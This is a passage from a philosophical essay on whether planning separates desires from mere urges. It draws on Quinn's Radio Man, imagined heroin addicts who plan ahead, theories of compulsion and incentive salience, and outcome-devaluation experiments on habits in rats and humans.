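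Her joke is fair, but it doesn't show that Lewis is wrong. He needs a general term for his theory of motivation, and this one works. But it can't help us with Radio Man, because we would still have to ask which of his desires are urges. Switching between the broad and narrow senses would be a mistake. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, discusses the complaint that philosophers use the broad sense to make it seem obvious that desires lie behind all action, then draw conclusions that need the narrow one. He responds by adopting a narrower sense, in which a desire also directs attention towards its object and brings pleasure when that object looks more likely.

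Cold desires are a problem for the view that all desire requires feeling attracted. Smithies and Weiss avoid this problem by limiting their claim to basic desires. The voter wants Meane hired because he believes that hiring the best candidate would be good, so he wants it for a reason. Similarly, someone may want to take cod liver oil for her joints without feeling at all drawn to it.

Wayne Davis thinks that the word "desire" has two meanings. *Appetitive* desire is an appetite or liking for something, and is a better guide to what will please a person than to what she will do, for which *volitive* desire is the better guide. A dieter refusing cake may have an appetitive desire for it and a volitive desire to go without. Only volitive desires can rest on reasons, respond to judgements of value or follow from intentions, so anyone who intends to do something has a volitive desire to do it.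 According to Davis, appetite influences volition but volition does not influence appetite, so deciding to like cod liver oil doesn't make it taste better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who hold that states other than desires in the fullest sense can also move someone to act.

Davis's distinction explains the feeling that Radio Man both does and doesn't want to turn on the radio. If he intends to press the switch, he has a volitive desire to press it but no appetite for doing so. But the distinction doesn't separate desires from urges, since intending something for two seconds is enough for a volitive desire, and someone who is itching has an appetite for scratching. The planning test adds the question of how far Radio Man's volitive desires extend beyond the switch and into the future.

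### A Radio Man who plans

Suppose Martin is a version of Radio Man who has everything the planning test requires but lacks what most of the other accounts require. He takes a job in a radio shop because it has sixty radios and lets its staff turn them on. A garden centre had offered him more money, and he likes plants. He keeps batteries in four sizes at home for the silent radios he expects to come across, and at the end of each month he replaces the ones he has used. He has a policy of never passing a silent radio without turning it on, so he leaves ten minutes early for appointments.

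Martin doesn't do any of this to relieve tension. Silence doesn't bother him, and he has no interest in a pill that would calm him down. The prospect of a radio playing doesn't attract him, and he doesn't like the result. If someone asks him what is good about radios being on, he sincerely answers "nothing."

| Account | Quinn's Radio Man | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Planning test | Mere urge | Desire |
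| Quinn | No reason to turn on radios; undecided about desire | The same |
| Scanlon | Mere urge | Mere urge, unless radios figure as reasons in his choices |
| Smith | A disposition that explains action, without the usual liking | The same |
| Smithies and Weiss | No desire | No desire |
| Schroeder | Depends on what he learns from | Depends on what he learns from |
| Lewis | Desire | Desire |
| Davis | Brief volitive desire, no appetite | Lasting volitive desires, no appetite |

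For Smithies and Weiss, Martin's planning makes no difference because it only adds means. If he has no reason to press a switch, he has no reason to buy a battery so that he can press it. This is plausible about reasons but much less plausible about desires. On their account, wanting the cod liver oil is wanting to be free of joint pain and believing that the oil will help. Martin has no basic desire for radios to be on, and he doesn't believe that their being on has any value. Their account therefore implies that he doesn't want the batteries or the job, even though he filled in the job application and turned down a better offer.

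Smithies and Weiss can say that Martin is motivated to do these things, since they accept motivational states besides desires. But they would have to put his state in the same category as the urge to vomit, and the two have little in common. His motivation lasts through the night, and it leads him to compare employers and take account of battery sizes. Even if we reserve the word "desire" for states that involve attraction, we will need to divide up the remaining motivational states, and the obvious place to divide them is between Martin's state and that of Quinn's Radio Man.

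Martin's case also weakens one part of their argument. They say that Radio Man can learn of his disposition only by observing himself, but Martin knows his policy without observing himself, because he adopted it. Their other point still holds, since Martin can't give himself a reason to turn on radios just by adopting a policy of doing so. If he could, anyone could create a reason to do anything.

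Scanlon has a harder choice. When Martin compared the shop with the garden centre, the sixty radios counted in the shop's favour. If that means they seemed to him to be a reason for taking the job, then Martin has Scanlon's evaluative element, and the case is not quite possible as described. Planning for something would then involve some evaluation of it, and Scanlon's account and the planning test would agree about Martin. On Copp and Sobel's reading, Scanlon holds that people act intentionally only when something seems to them to be a reason, so if the radios did not seem like a reason, Scanlon would have to deny that Martin applied for the job intentionally.

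It is not clear that people can give something weight in a decision while seeing nothing in its favour. A clerk may plan her week around a deadline she thinks is pointless, but she does so to keep her job, and Martin has no such further purpose. Copp and Sobel offer a case from Smith that is a little closer to Martin's. A vain man walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He would honestly deny that he goes there to look at himself, or that seeing himself strikes him as a reason to go. He still seems to want to look in the mirror, but he probably enjoys it, which Martin doesn't.

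Sinhababu might doubt that anyone could be like Martin. He says his theory describes human beings, not every possible agent. If desires in human beings always bring some pleasure when their objects become more likely, a real Martin would feel at least a little satisfaction when the shop hired him. That would explain why the case is so hard to imagine, and it would mean that in practice the accounts conflict about adults less often than the table suggests. But we could still ask whether that satisfaction or his planning matters more to making his state a desire.

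Suppose someone offers him a cure for his disposition to turn on radios. If he wants radios to be on, he has a reason, from his own point of view, to hesitate, since after the cure he will walk past them. Accepting the cure wouldn't show that he lacks the desire, because someone can happily take a pill to suppress her appetite while wanting her lunch. But if he refuses, and explains that nobody would turn the radios on, it would be very odd to deny that he wants them on. He can't say why it matters, and perhaps it doesn't, so the most natural description is that he wants something pointless.

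## Compulsion and the addict who plans ahead

Martin sees nothing good in radios but plans for them anyway, and nothing in his story suggests that he would struggle to stop. Many people with addictions plan just as carefully, yet we often say that they can't help what they do. If that is right, someone can pass the planning test while acting under compulsion, and we need to know whether this counts against the test.

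### Irresistible desires

On the traditional philosophical definition, an action is compulsive only if it results from an irresistible desire, meaning one that the person cannot resist acting on at that moment. In *Addictive actions* (2013), Edmund Henden, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, adds that what a person can resist depends on her circumstances. A woman who usually can't stop herself washing her hands might manage it if someone threatened to kill her child. The threat changes her circumstances, so her success doesn't show that she could have stopped without it.

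Addiction seems to fit the traditional definition. In *Craving for drugs* (2024), Hanna Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, quotes a famous passage in which a drinker says he would walk in front of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Henden gives less dramatic evidence. Addicts often keep using drugs while judging that they have better reasons to stop, and many sincerely try to resist, find it hard and fail. But we would expect all this even if resisting were very difficult but not impossible.

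### Rats, vouchers and pilots

Early experiments on rats seemed to support the story about the rum, but the rats lived alone in bare chambers with little else to do. Pickard describes how rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed a lever for it again and again and neglected their food and water. Within three weeks, 90% had died.

Serge Ahmed later gave rats two levers, one for a drug and one for sweet water, and withdrew both as soon as a rat had chosen. About 90% of the rats chose the water, even when the drug dose was high, when the water took many more presses, or when a rat had long been taking more and more of the drug. Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats company instead of water, and almost 100% preferred it to the drug, although these rats already lived with others. They chose the drug only if company came with a fairly strong electric shock or after a long delay. Timing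 also matters in the experiments with sweet water. The water arrives within seconds, while the drug takes longer to work, and when experimenters delayed both rewards, the rats' choices shifted towards the drug.

For people, the nearest equivalent is a trial that rewards them for abstaining. Henden reports figures that the psychologist Gene Heyman collected from a treatment programme for cocaine addicts. The patients received practical help, such as advice on finding a better job, and each urine test that showed no drugs earned them a voucher for modest goods such as cinema passes and sports equipment. The vouchers became more valuable with each week of abstinence and fell back to their lowest value after a positive test. In one early experiment, about 70% of these patients abstained continuously for the first five weeks, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had traditional counselling.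 In a later study that followed patients after the vouchers had stopped, the proportion who were free of drugs rose from 60% to almost 80% over the year.

If nobody could resist the desire for cocaine, it is hard to see how the offer of a cinema pass could lead anyone to refuse the drug. Henden also points out that addicts often quit without help. According to Pickard, most people who meet the diagnostic criteria for a substance use disorder eventually see themselves as recovered, though usually after some relapses.

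This evidence is limited because an incentive may increase an addict's control as well as give her a reason to use the control she already has. A urine test every few days might keep her mind on her goal, or leave her less time to think about cocaine, and so give her more control during the programme than she had before it. She would then be like the hand-washer whose child is in danger.

It is also easy to overlook the people who fail when looking only at averages. In *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation* (2016), Robert Noggle discusses studies of addicted airline pilots and physicians who would lose their jobs if they tested positive. Between 80% and 90% of them abstained, which Heyman takes to show that addicts respond to clear and immediate consequences. But Noggle thinks the best case for compulsion comes from the other 10% to 20%, who kept using drugs and risked careers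 they had spent years building.

Pickard doubts that *any* desire could be irresistible. She imagines a man with alcohol use disorder who is about to drink his first vodka of the day when the bartender convinces him that the glass contains poison. He still craves vodka, but he won't drink, because he no longer believes that drinking from the glass would get him any. She argues that if a desire explains what someone does, his beliefs must help explain it too, so his behaviour will change when his beliefs do.

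This shows that the man can refrain from drinking what is in the glass, but not that he can refrain from drinking vodka, and Pickard accepts that he would probably get up and find another bar. In a better example of hers, the glass has a one in ten chance of containing poison. She predicts that some people with his condition would refuse this drink, even though it would probably satisfy them. That is plausible, but unlike the voucher figures, it is only a prediction.

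### Compulsive but free

Henden accepts that addicts can usually resist, but he still thinks that their drug use is compulsive. On his view, an act can be both compulsive and free, where "free" means only that the person is able to refrain from it. He distinguishes desires, which represent their objects as good in some way, from inclinations, which a cue can trigger whether or not the person sees anything good in the act. His inclinations are close to what we have been calling urges. He holds that an action is compulsive if and only if it meets three conditions:

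1. It belongs to a pattern of behaviour that the person regularly repeats in characteristic circumstances.
2. Inclinations to act in this way drive her to do so.
3. She would go on acting in this way even if she had no desire to, judged that she had better reasons to refrain, and made an effort that would be enough for a normal person with equally strong desires and inclinations.

The third condition leaves her free, because she would succeed if she tried even harder. It also explains why we judge addicts less harshly than some other people who act against their better judgement. If a heroin addict and a curious first-time user both inject the drug while thinking they shouldn't, we criticise the first-time user more, since she could have stopped herself with much less effort.

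It may seem odd that someone who wants to stop, and could stop by trying harder, doesn't try harder. Henden suggests that resisting gets harder the longer it goes on, so she may keep underestimating how much effort she needs. Repeated failure may also have lowered her expectations, so that she tries less hard without realising it. These explanations are reasonable, but they make his view hard to test. If someone has made fifty sincere attempts and failed every time, we need evidence that a greater effort would have worked, not just the assumption that she could have made one.

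Noggle asks why most people so rarely have to resist a disastrous temptation. He describes writing his paper at two o'clock on a Wednesday afternoon, with half a bottle of whiskey twenty feet away and two hours before he has to drive to collect his children from school. He likes whiskey and doubts that his self-control is better than average, yet he isn't resisting anything, because he feels no temptation to get drunk.

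He thinks people have a mechanism that automatically removes the motivation to do something they see as disastrous or repugnant. He calls this *quashing*. It differs from overcoming a motivation, which usually leaves some temptation. Someone who turns down a doughnut for the sake of her health may still want it, but if she learns that it has rat droppings in it, she stops wanting it.

Noggle's hypothesis is that addiction impairs quashing, so an addict may still be tempted when she knows that using the drug would ruin her. Her desire is irresistible only in a weak sense that Noggle takes from James Stacey Taylor. She need not satisfy it every time it arises, but nobody can hold out for ever, so she must eventually satisfy it unless something prevents her. Noggle cites a study of alcoholics who were taking disulfiram, a drug they knew would make them violently ill if they drank. Their urge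 to drink right away was no weaker. The result fits his hypothesis, although it would be stronger evidence if we knew that ordinary drinkers lose the urge in the same situation.

A person might also give in eventually even if no single craving is especially hard to resist. Pickard favours an explanation by Chandra Sripada, who points out that self-control depends on several mental processes, all of which sometimes go wrong. The more often someone has to exercise control, the more likely she is to slip at least once. Suppose a woman has a 99% chance of resisting each craving, and each outcome is independent. Her chance of resisting all 200 cravings in a series is then about 13%.

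### How wanting outruns liking

None of this explains why an addict's motivation is so strong in the first place. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an influential explanation in 1993, which they called incentive salience. In *The Addict in Us All* (2014), Brendan Dill and Richard Holton set it out for philosophers, with most of the details coming from work on rats. It goes roughly as follows:

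1. A rat eats something it enjoys, and its brain releases dopamine, normally in proportion to how rewarding the food is.
2. The dopamine leaves the rat with a lasting disposition to want that food.
3. Later, the sight of the food, or of something the rat associates with it, triggers this disposition, and the rat goes after the food.
4. An addictive drug raises dopamine levels directly, however much or little pleasure it gives, so it leaves behind a disposition that is far too strong.
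5. Repeated use makes the brain's system for wanting more sensitive to the drug and its cues, but it doesn't do the same to the system for liking.
6. Eventually, a cue can make someone crave a drug that she no longer expects to enjoy.

The main evidence comes from experiments that measure how much a rat likes something by its facial movements and how much it wants it by the effort it makes. In the key experiment, researchers raised rats' dopamine levels with amphetamine. According to Dill and Holton, the rats then worked much harder for a reward even when it gave them no pleasure. When other researchers lowered dopamine levels by genetic modification, the animals failed to work even for things that would have given them great pleasure.

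Some evidence suggests the same separation in people. Henden describes a 1991 study of former addicts who could inject themselves with morphine or cocaine. Some doses were too weak for them to feel any effect, yet they injected these doses significantly more often than a placebo.

Dill and Holton contrast incentive-salience desires with what they call *cognitive* desires, which depend on the person's reasons. Suppose you start to want a new gadget, then find that reviewers all say it is clumsy and badly made. Your desire goes away without your having to resist it. An incentive-salience desire would persist despite the bad reviews. Dill and Holton emphasise that everyone has incentive-salience desires, such as a craving for chocolate after one has had enough. They think that addictive drugs change how people acquire these desires and how strong the desires become, without creating a new kind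 of desire.

Later brain research fits this view. Pickard describes a 2023 study by Leonie Koban and colleagues, who found a pattern of brain activity that predicted how strongly people said they craved either drugs or food. The cues that set off this pattern were different for smokers and people with alcohol or cocaine use disorders than for other people. Their response to drug cues looked much like healthy people's response to food.

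Philosophers who accept the theory still disagree about whether to call this kind of wanting desire. Dill and Holton do, but Henden calls it only an inclination, because the person need not see anything good in the drug. This is the same dispute as the one over Radio Man, and the brain research can't settle it.

### Why people crave drugs

In 2024, Pickard still thought incentive salience was a good explanation of why cravings are so strong in the presence of drug cues. But she thinks people also crave drugs for other reasons, and that "craving" is now used to explain too many different things.

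She calls the cravings that incentive salience explains *cue-induced*. People with such a craving may be unable to say what they want the drug for, because they may want it only for itself. Other cravings are *goal-focused*, meaning that people want the drug for what they know from experience it does for them. In a study of people addicted to both cocaine and heroin, David Epstein and colleagues found that they tended to take cocaine when things were going well and heroin when they were sad or angry. This makes sense if cocaine is exciting and heroin is comforting. Still other cravings are *attachment-based*, because the drug has become something like a friend or a lover. A homeless man in one ethnographic study compares heroin to running into an old friend in the street.

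Pickard adds that some people with addictions don't experience cravings. Even those who do may spend only a small part of the day craving, because she uses the word to mean a desire to take a drug now, or at least very soon. It is therefore unclear what motivates an addict who does something today in order to take a drug next month.

### Three weeks of preparation

Leah, a bookkeeper addicted to heroin, learns that her husband will be away for a weekend in three weeks. She starts taking an extra twenty pounds out of the bank every few days, too little for him to notice. Her usual supplier has gone to prison, so she twice has coffee with a man she dislikes, to get another supplier's name. She tells her sister that she will be walking in the hills that weekend, with no phone signal, and she moves a dental appointment from the Saturday to the following week. She also says she hates what heroin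 is doing to her, and she has sincerely tried to stop four times and failed.

Addicts commonly plan ahead. Pickard says that getting drugs typically requires "planning, scheming, and flexibility", especially if they are illegal. Susanne Uusitalo, in *Addiction in Action* (2015), argues that addicts are to some extent "proactive" about their addiction, rather than only reacting to the situations they find themselves in.

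Leah easily meets the first two conditionals of the planning test. She takes steps now to get heroin later, and she rearranges other plans that threaten to get in the way. If she also makes a point of keeping some cash hidden at home, she meets the third. Yet she may well be acting compulsively. If the test were supposed to pick out desires in a sense that excludes compulsion, she would be a counterexample.

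### Do her plans serve a real desire?

The simplest reply is that Leah does desire heroin, and that people can act compulsively on their desires. Frankfurt said much the same of his unwilling addict, who disowns his desire for the drug but still has it. If so, Leah's planning is evidence that she has more than a mere urge, and we need other evidence to find out whether she could stop.

Urges alone do not seem to explain Leah's planning. Dill and Holton say that the mere thought of a drug can trigger an incentive-salience desire, so someone might object that perhaps she has such a thought each time she passes a cash machine, and takes out another twenty pounds because of it. But if she were acting only on a craving for heroin now, we would expect her to spend the money that night. To save it for three weeks, she has to resist the same cravings that the objection uses to explain her saving.

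Henden's account has a similar problem. He allows that compulsive behaviour can be flexible, because an inclination's content can be very general, such as "do drugs now!", leaving the person to work out how. This would explain why Leah looks for another dealer when hers doesn't answer, but not why she moves her dental appointment.

Leah's plans also don't fit neatly into Dill and Holton's division. They argue that incentive-salience desires can't motivate people to pursue long-term goals, by which they mean goals whose benefits come long after the person achieves them, such as passing an exam or giving up a drug. Heroin brings its benefit as soon as she takes it, even if it takes her three weeks to get. So their argument doesn't rule out that an incentive-salience desire for heroin motivates her plan, though it is hard to see how such a desire could motivate her to have coffee with a man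 she dislikes.

A cognitive desire could more easily make the addict's planning possible, but it should disappear if she stops believing in the reasons for it. Suppose a friend convinces her that, after so many years of use, she will get almost nothing out of the heroin. If she goes ahead anyway, her motive supports planning like a cognitive desire, yet it persists after she learns this, as an incentive-salience desire would. There may be many mixed motives of this kind.

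Timothy Schroeder would object to the first reply for a different reason. According to Noggle, Schroeder thinks that drugs strengthen motivation by bypassing the reward system's normal workings, so that an addict's motivation to take a drug is stronger than her desire for it. On this view, the part of her motivation that comes from addiction is not desire. Schroeder could accept that Leah has some desire for heroin and still deny that this desire accounts for all her trouble. But whatever accounts for the rest also helps her choose between suppliers and deceive her sister. If we refuse to call it desire, we face the same problem that Smithies and Weiss had with Martin's planning.

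Henden's third condition explains how Leah's drug use could be compulsive even if all her planning comes from a desire. Suppose her desire for heroin vanished tomorrow. She would stop saving and forget about the new supplier. But if someone offered her heroin on the Saturday, she might still take it despite a real effort to refuse. Her desire explains the three weeks of preparation, but her inclination would have been enough to make her use the drug once it was in front of her. So the fact that she planned to use heroin doesn't mean she would have avoided it if she hadn't wanted it.

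### Do they serve only relief?

Another reply is that Leah doesn't want heroin at all, but expects terrible urges while she is alone that weekend and is arranging to be rid of them. As with the Radio Man who carries batteries to prevent unbearable tension, we can check this by offering her a pill. It would prevent both withdrawal and craving for the whole weekend and be as cheap and easy to get as the heroin. If she would still prefer the heroin, she is planning for more than relief.

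If she chose the pill, we would need to interpret her choice carefully, because a pill that prevents craving might also remove a desire for heroin, and she could have other reasons to welcome that. It would help to know whether she felt she was missing something when she took it.

We also have to distinguish relieving an urge from relieving other distress. Many people take heroin to escape grief, fear or loneliness, which would trouble them even if they had never tried the drug. If Leah is one of them, she wants heroin as a means to feeling better. Even withdrawal doesn't automatically make people want the drug. Pickard describes patients who become dependent on opioids in hospital, go home, and think they have caught flu. They feel dreadful, but they don't crave opioids, because they don't know opioids would help.

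Research on smokers makes it less likely that people like Leah are planning only for relief from urges. Pickard cites a 2010 study by Reuven Dar and colleagues, which found that smokers had cravings of similar strength on long and short flights. The cravings came towards the end of the flight, when the smokers believed they would soon be able to smoke. If heroin works the same way, Leah's preparations help to bring on the urge they are meant to relieve, and she would crave heroin less over the weekend if she had no money and no supplier. She may not realise this, and heroin withdrawal is much worse than a few hours without a cigarette. But if she does realise it and carries on preparing, relief from urges can't be her only aim.

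If this second reply is true of some addicts, they still pass the planning test for a desire to be free of their urges, and our only mistake would be about what they wanted.

### Is it a matter of degree?

A third reply is that we shouldn't expect a simple answer. One man leaves the house to find heroin when a craving strikes, and goes home if the first dealer is out. Another buys some on Friday because he knows he will want it on Saturday. Leah prepares three weeks ahead and changes several other arrangements. We could say that each of them is moved partly by a desire and partly by an urge, in different proportions.

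This is a sensible way to describe the middle cases. We can apply it by looking at how far ahead someone prepares, how many other plans she adjusts, and whether she sticks to her plan through days when she feels no craving. But someone who plans more is not necessarily less compulsive. Henden, who also thinks that compulsion comes in degrees, measures it by how much more effort a person needs in order to refrain than a normal person would. By that measure, planning and compulsion can increase together. A man who takes heroin only when a friend offers it has no need to plan, while a man who becomes very ill after a day without it has to make sure he doesn't run out, so he keeps a reserve, knows three suppliers and never travels without checking what he can get at the other end.

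The first reply therefore seems the best, but the second gives us a reason to check what the plans are for, and the third helps with people who plan only a little. Planning for heroin is good evidence of a desire rather than a mere urge, but it isn't evidence that the person could easily stop.

### Planning to use and planning not to

Suppose that Omar, who is also addicted to heroin, will be alone on the same weekend and has the same three weeks to prepare. He gives his bank card to his brother, deletes his supplier's number and invites a friend to stay. On Saturday afternoon, while the friend is out for an hour, a man Omar used to buy from comes to the door and offers him heroin on credit, and Omar takes it.

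By Saturday evening, Omar and Leah have done the same thing. But Omar's plans, like the dieter's precautions against cake, are no evidence that he desires heroin. To find out whether he has more than an urge, we would have to ask what he would do if heroin became harmless and nobody minded his taking it. If he started setting money aside for next month's heroin, he probably already desired it. If he took heroin only when someone put it in front of him, his motive looks like a mere urge, even though he has just given in to it after three weeks of planning against it.

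Real addicts often make plans to get the drug and plans to avoid it. Leah might delete the new supplier's number on Monday and ask for it again on Thursday. We don't need to decide which action shows what she "really" wants, because she can have conflicting desires and plan for both.

Richard Holton uses Bratman's theory to explain how plans like Omar's can work. As Doug McConnell describes in *Narrative Self-Constitution and Recovery from Addiction* (2016), Holton thinks that ordinary temptation temporarily corrupts a person's judgement, so that she thinks the tempting option is best. Addictive temptation can also bypass her judgement, so that she takes the drug without ever thinking it worth taking. In both cases, waiting to decide at the time is risky. She does better to form an intention beforehand, such as "I will walk home the long way to avoid the pub", and carry it out without reconsidering.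 She can also adopt a policy, such as never having more than two drinks.

A resolution like this succeeds only if she keeps it stable, and Holton thinks that refusing to reconsider takes willpower. He holds that willpower is limited, so a long or frequent temptation may use it up. She will then reconsider, and because temptation has corrupted or bypassed her judgement, she will form a new intention to give in. Holton relies on research into *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. Noggle notes that critics have questioned whether every kind of task draws on the same supply of willpower. He thinks it is safer to claim only that any one persistent temptation gets harder to resist over time, which would be enough to explain why resolutions fail.

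Bratman's norms of coherence and consistency apply to resolutions too. Omar's resolution included no plan for the hour when his friend was out. Someone who intends to stay sober may also have to stop meeting the same friends in the same pub.

But the features of intentions that help Omar can also work against recovery. On the second Tuesday, Leah wakes up with no craving and sees clearly what she could lose that weekend. This would be an excellent time to reconsider, but she settled the question two weeks ago, she has already saved most of the money, and her sister believes the story about the hills. Reluctance to reopen settled questions is supposed to help people resist temptation, but here it keeps Leah committed to her plan to use heroin. Whether stability helps her depends on which intention she formed first.

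Holton's account deals mostly with people who give in to strong temptation. McConnell points out that some addicts form an intention to use drugs without any overwhelming temptation, because drug use fits their idea of who they are. A man who sees himself as a hopeless addict may find it easy to imagine selling drugs and very hard to imagine holding down a job, even if he would much rather have the job. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell writes that each time he raised a bottle to his lips he could have done otherwise, but did "what my identity and history demanded". McConnell argues that such people may need to change the story they tell about themselves, as well as their plans.

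He accepts that some addicts who plan ahead may only be rationalising a desire for the drug. To tell the difference, we could ask what a man who saves up for heroin would do if he came to see himself as someone with a future, while heroin remained as cheap and pleasant as before. If he stopped saving for it, he had probably been planning to go on being the person he thought he was, and heroin was just part of that.

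## Whether acting on an urge is pursuing a goal

Omar spent three weeks arranging not to take heroin, then took it when a man came to his door with some. If he would never have set out to get it, his motive looks like a mere urge. But his behavior was more than a reflex. He answered the door, agreed to owe the man money and got the drug ready without spilling it. He seems to have been pursuing something for those few minutes, so it would be odd to conclude from his lack of planning that he had no goal.

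### Pupils, hands and long pursuits

People use "goal" loosely for three different things. The first is a regular result of a movement that nobody is aiming at. When a woman enters a dark room, her pupils widen and let in more light, but she isn't doing anything. The second is an outcome that a person guides a movement towards here and now, as Radio Man does when he steers his hand around a vase to reach the switch. The third is an outcome that a person pursues over time, as Ruth did when she bought batteries on Tuesday for a power cut on Thursday. The planning test is for pursuit over time, so a motive that fails it might still guide what someone does at the moment, or it might only set off a movement.

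In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt wants to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality*). Donald Davidson and others had looked for the difference in what causes a movement, such as an intention, or a desire together with a belief. Frankfurt thinks the difference depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is going on. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents his account as an alternative to causal theories like Davidson's.

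Guidance doesn't require constant adjustment. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be so satisfied with its speed and direction that he never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in if it drifts. Guidance also doesn't require much of a mind. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy has tied strings to them and moves them in the same pattern.

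The readiness to correct must also belong to the agent. A woman's body adjusts her pupils whenever the light changes, but *she* doesn't adjust them. It is hard to say exactly what makes the readiness hers. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes a similar worry about causal theories: the agent seems to disappear if we mention only events in her head and the movements they cause. Defenders of those theories reply that the events include her own thoughts. The worry matters less for Radio Man, who notices the vase and moves his hand to avoid it, than it will for tics.

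Guiding a movement requires being ready to correct it for as long as it lasts, which may be two seconds, while planning requires an intention that lasts until some later occasion. So a state can fail the planning test and still guide an act, as the spider's presumably does. A state can also pass the planning test without guiding an act. For example, a man may plan all week to be asleep by ten on Friday, and turn down an invitation because of this plan, but he doesn't guide himself into sleep as he guides his hand to the lamp.

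O'Brien describes a cat that stalks a pigeon, sees a large dog coming and goes to lie in the sun until the dog has moved away. We can suppose that the cat doesn't deliberate, or even recognise that it has two options. It finds the pigeon desirable and the dog threatening, and each of these reactions directly changes what it does. O'Brien still calls the stalking goal-directed. She also points out that people can act purposefully without having a purpose in mind, as when someone whistles while working or scratches out the eyes in a rival's photograph. She thinks such behaviour is purposeful because of its structure. Some events would interrupt the whistling, while others, such as taking a breath between phrases, are part of it.

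We can tell from how a person guides a movement where it is heading, but not whether they care about getting there. Suppose a man sets off to drive to the park on a Saturday, turns left where he does every weekday, and ends up at his office. He steered round every corner and stopped at the lights, so he guided the car to the office, even though he had no wish to be there.

### Making the reward worthless

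Psychologists use "goal-directed" in a way that excludes the drive to the office. On their criterion, an action is goal-directed only if it depends both on knowing that the act brings about a certain outcome and on what the outcome is currently worth to the agent. A habit, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the outcome is worth. The standard way to tell them apart is the outcome-devaluation test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

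1. The experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat until it is full or by giving it a drug that makes it sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, but they no longer deliver any pellets.

The last step matters because a rat that kept getting pellets could learn from them that pressing now leads to something disgusting. Without pellets, it can adjust immediately only by combining what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food.

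The second step takes care, because the injection might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the food. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes one precaution. Each rat had worked for both pellets and a sugar solution. Over five two-day cycles, the experimenters injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, on the days it got one of these foods, and with harmless salt water on the days it got the other. All the rats had therefore been ill, and the experimenters could compare how hard each one worked for the food it now disliked and the food it still liked.

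After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has become worthless, but after extensive training they go on pressing. Dickinson and his colleagues concluded that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, add that habits form more readily when the reward depends only loosely on the response.

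Both influences may matter for drugs. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports a test with rats that pressed a lever for sweetened alcohol. For some rats, the drink became available after varying lengths of time, so pressing faster earned little more of it. Pairing the drink with nausea didn't detectably change how much these rats pressed (17 rats had the pairing and 13 did not). It did reduce pressing among rats that had to press a varying number of times for the same drink, and among rats that worked for plain sugar water on the time-based schedule. But direct comparisons between the groups found no statistically significant differences, so we can't be confident that either the alcohol or the schedule was responsible.

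A well-trained rat may keep pressing a lever even when it won't eat the food that pressing once brought. It still guides its paw to press the lever, and if the lever were a little to the left, the paw would go left. Frankfurt can therefore correctly call the behaviour action, while psychologists can correctly call it habitual because the rat isn't pressing because of the food. With any urge, we can ask both whether the person guides the act and which outcome, if any, she is acting for.

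Devaluation is hard to apply to Radio Man because he never valued the sound of a radio, so we can't make it worth less to him. We can instead change his beliefs about the switch. Suppose he learns that the kitchen radio's switch is broken and the radio now works only from a button on the wall. If he goes to the button, he is trying to get the radio on. If he still presses the switch, knowing it does nothing, the sight of the radio is probably triggering a habit. Quinn's remark that he *tries* to turn radios on suggests that he would go to the button.

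### How hard it is to give people habits

Producing habits in human volunteers has turned out to be surprisingly hard, which casts some doubt on the idea that people form habits as rats do and that urges are often the result. Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to succeed in 2009. Their volunteers pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one. But the study had only 31 volunteers, who did the task in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to encourage habits.

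De Wit and colleagues then tried five times, using several tasks, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the wires to one wrist. The students' pedal-pressing fell by 74% on average for that wrist and 2% for the other, and the longer training made no reliable difference. A later version used unpleasant noises instead of shocks, with up to 96 practice trials per signal. Students pressed 79% less to prevent the noise that was no longer a threat, and the amount of training again had no clear effect.

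One of their two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment used M&Ms and popcorn. Volunteers who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days about 11,400 times. Both groups reduced their pressing equally for the snack they had just eaten too much of, but the longer-trained group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to. So an act can come to feel automatic while still depending on what its outcome is worth.

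None of this shows that people have no habits. Many volunteers kept pressing to some extent for things they no longer wanted, and de Wit and colleagues say more training might have made a difference. They also note that rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after a lot of training, and three of the five experiments gave volunteers such a choice.

Newer methods have done better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players, however, were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had more training and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude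 around half the participants in the first version of the task and 30% in the second, and they haven't yet shown that the task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

If a response doesn't depend on its outcome, a resolution about the outcome should do little to stop it. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues that supports this. People who planned what to do when they saw a particular picture made fewer mistaken presses than people who resolved not to press for a particular outcome. Perhaps Omar would have done better with a plan for the sight of a dealer at the door than with a resolution not to take heroin. The evidence is mixed, however. In another study, such plans disrupted a response that participants had practised for five days in the laboratory, but they didn't stop people from smoking.

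### The theory that compulsions are habits

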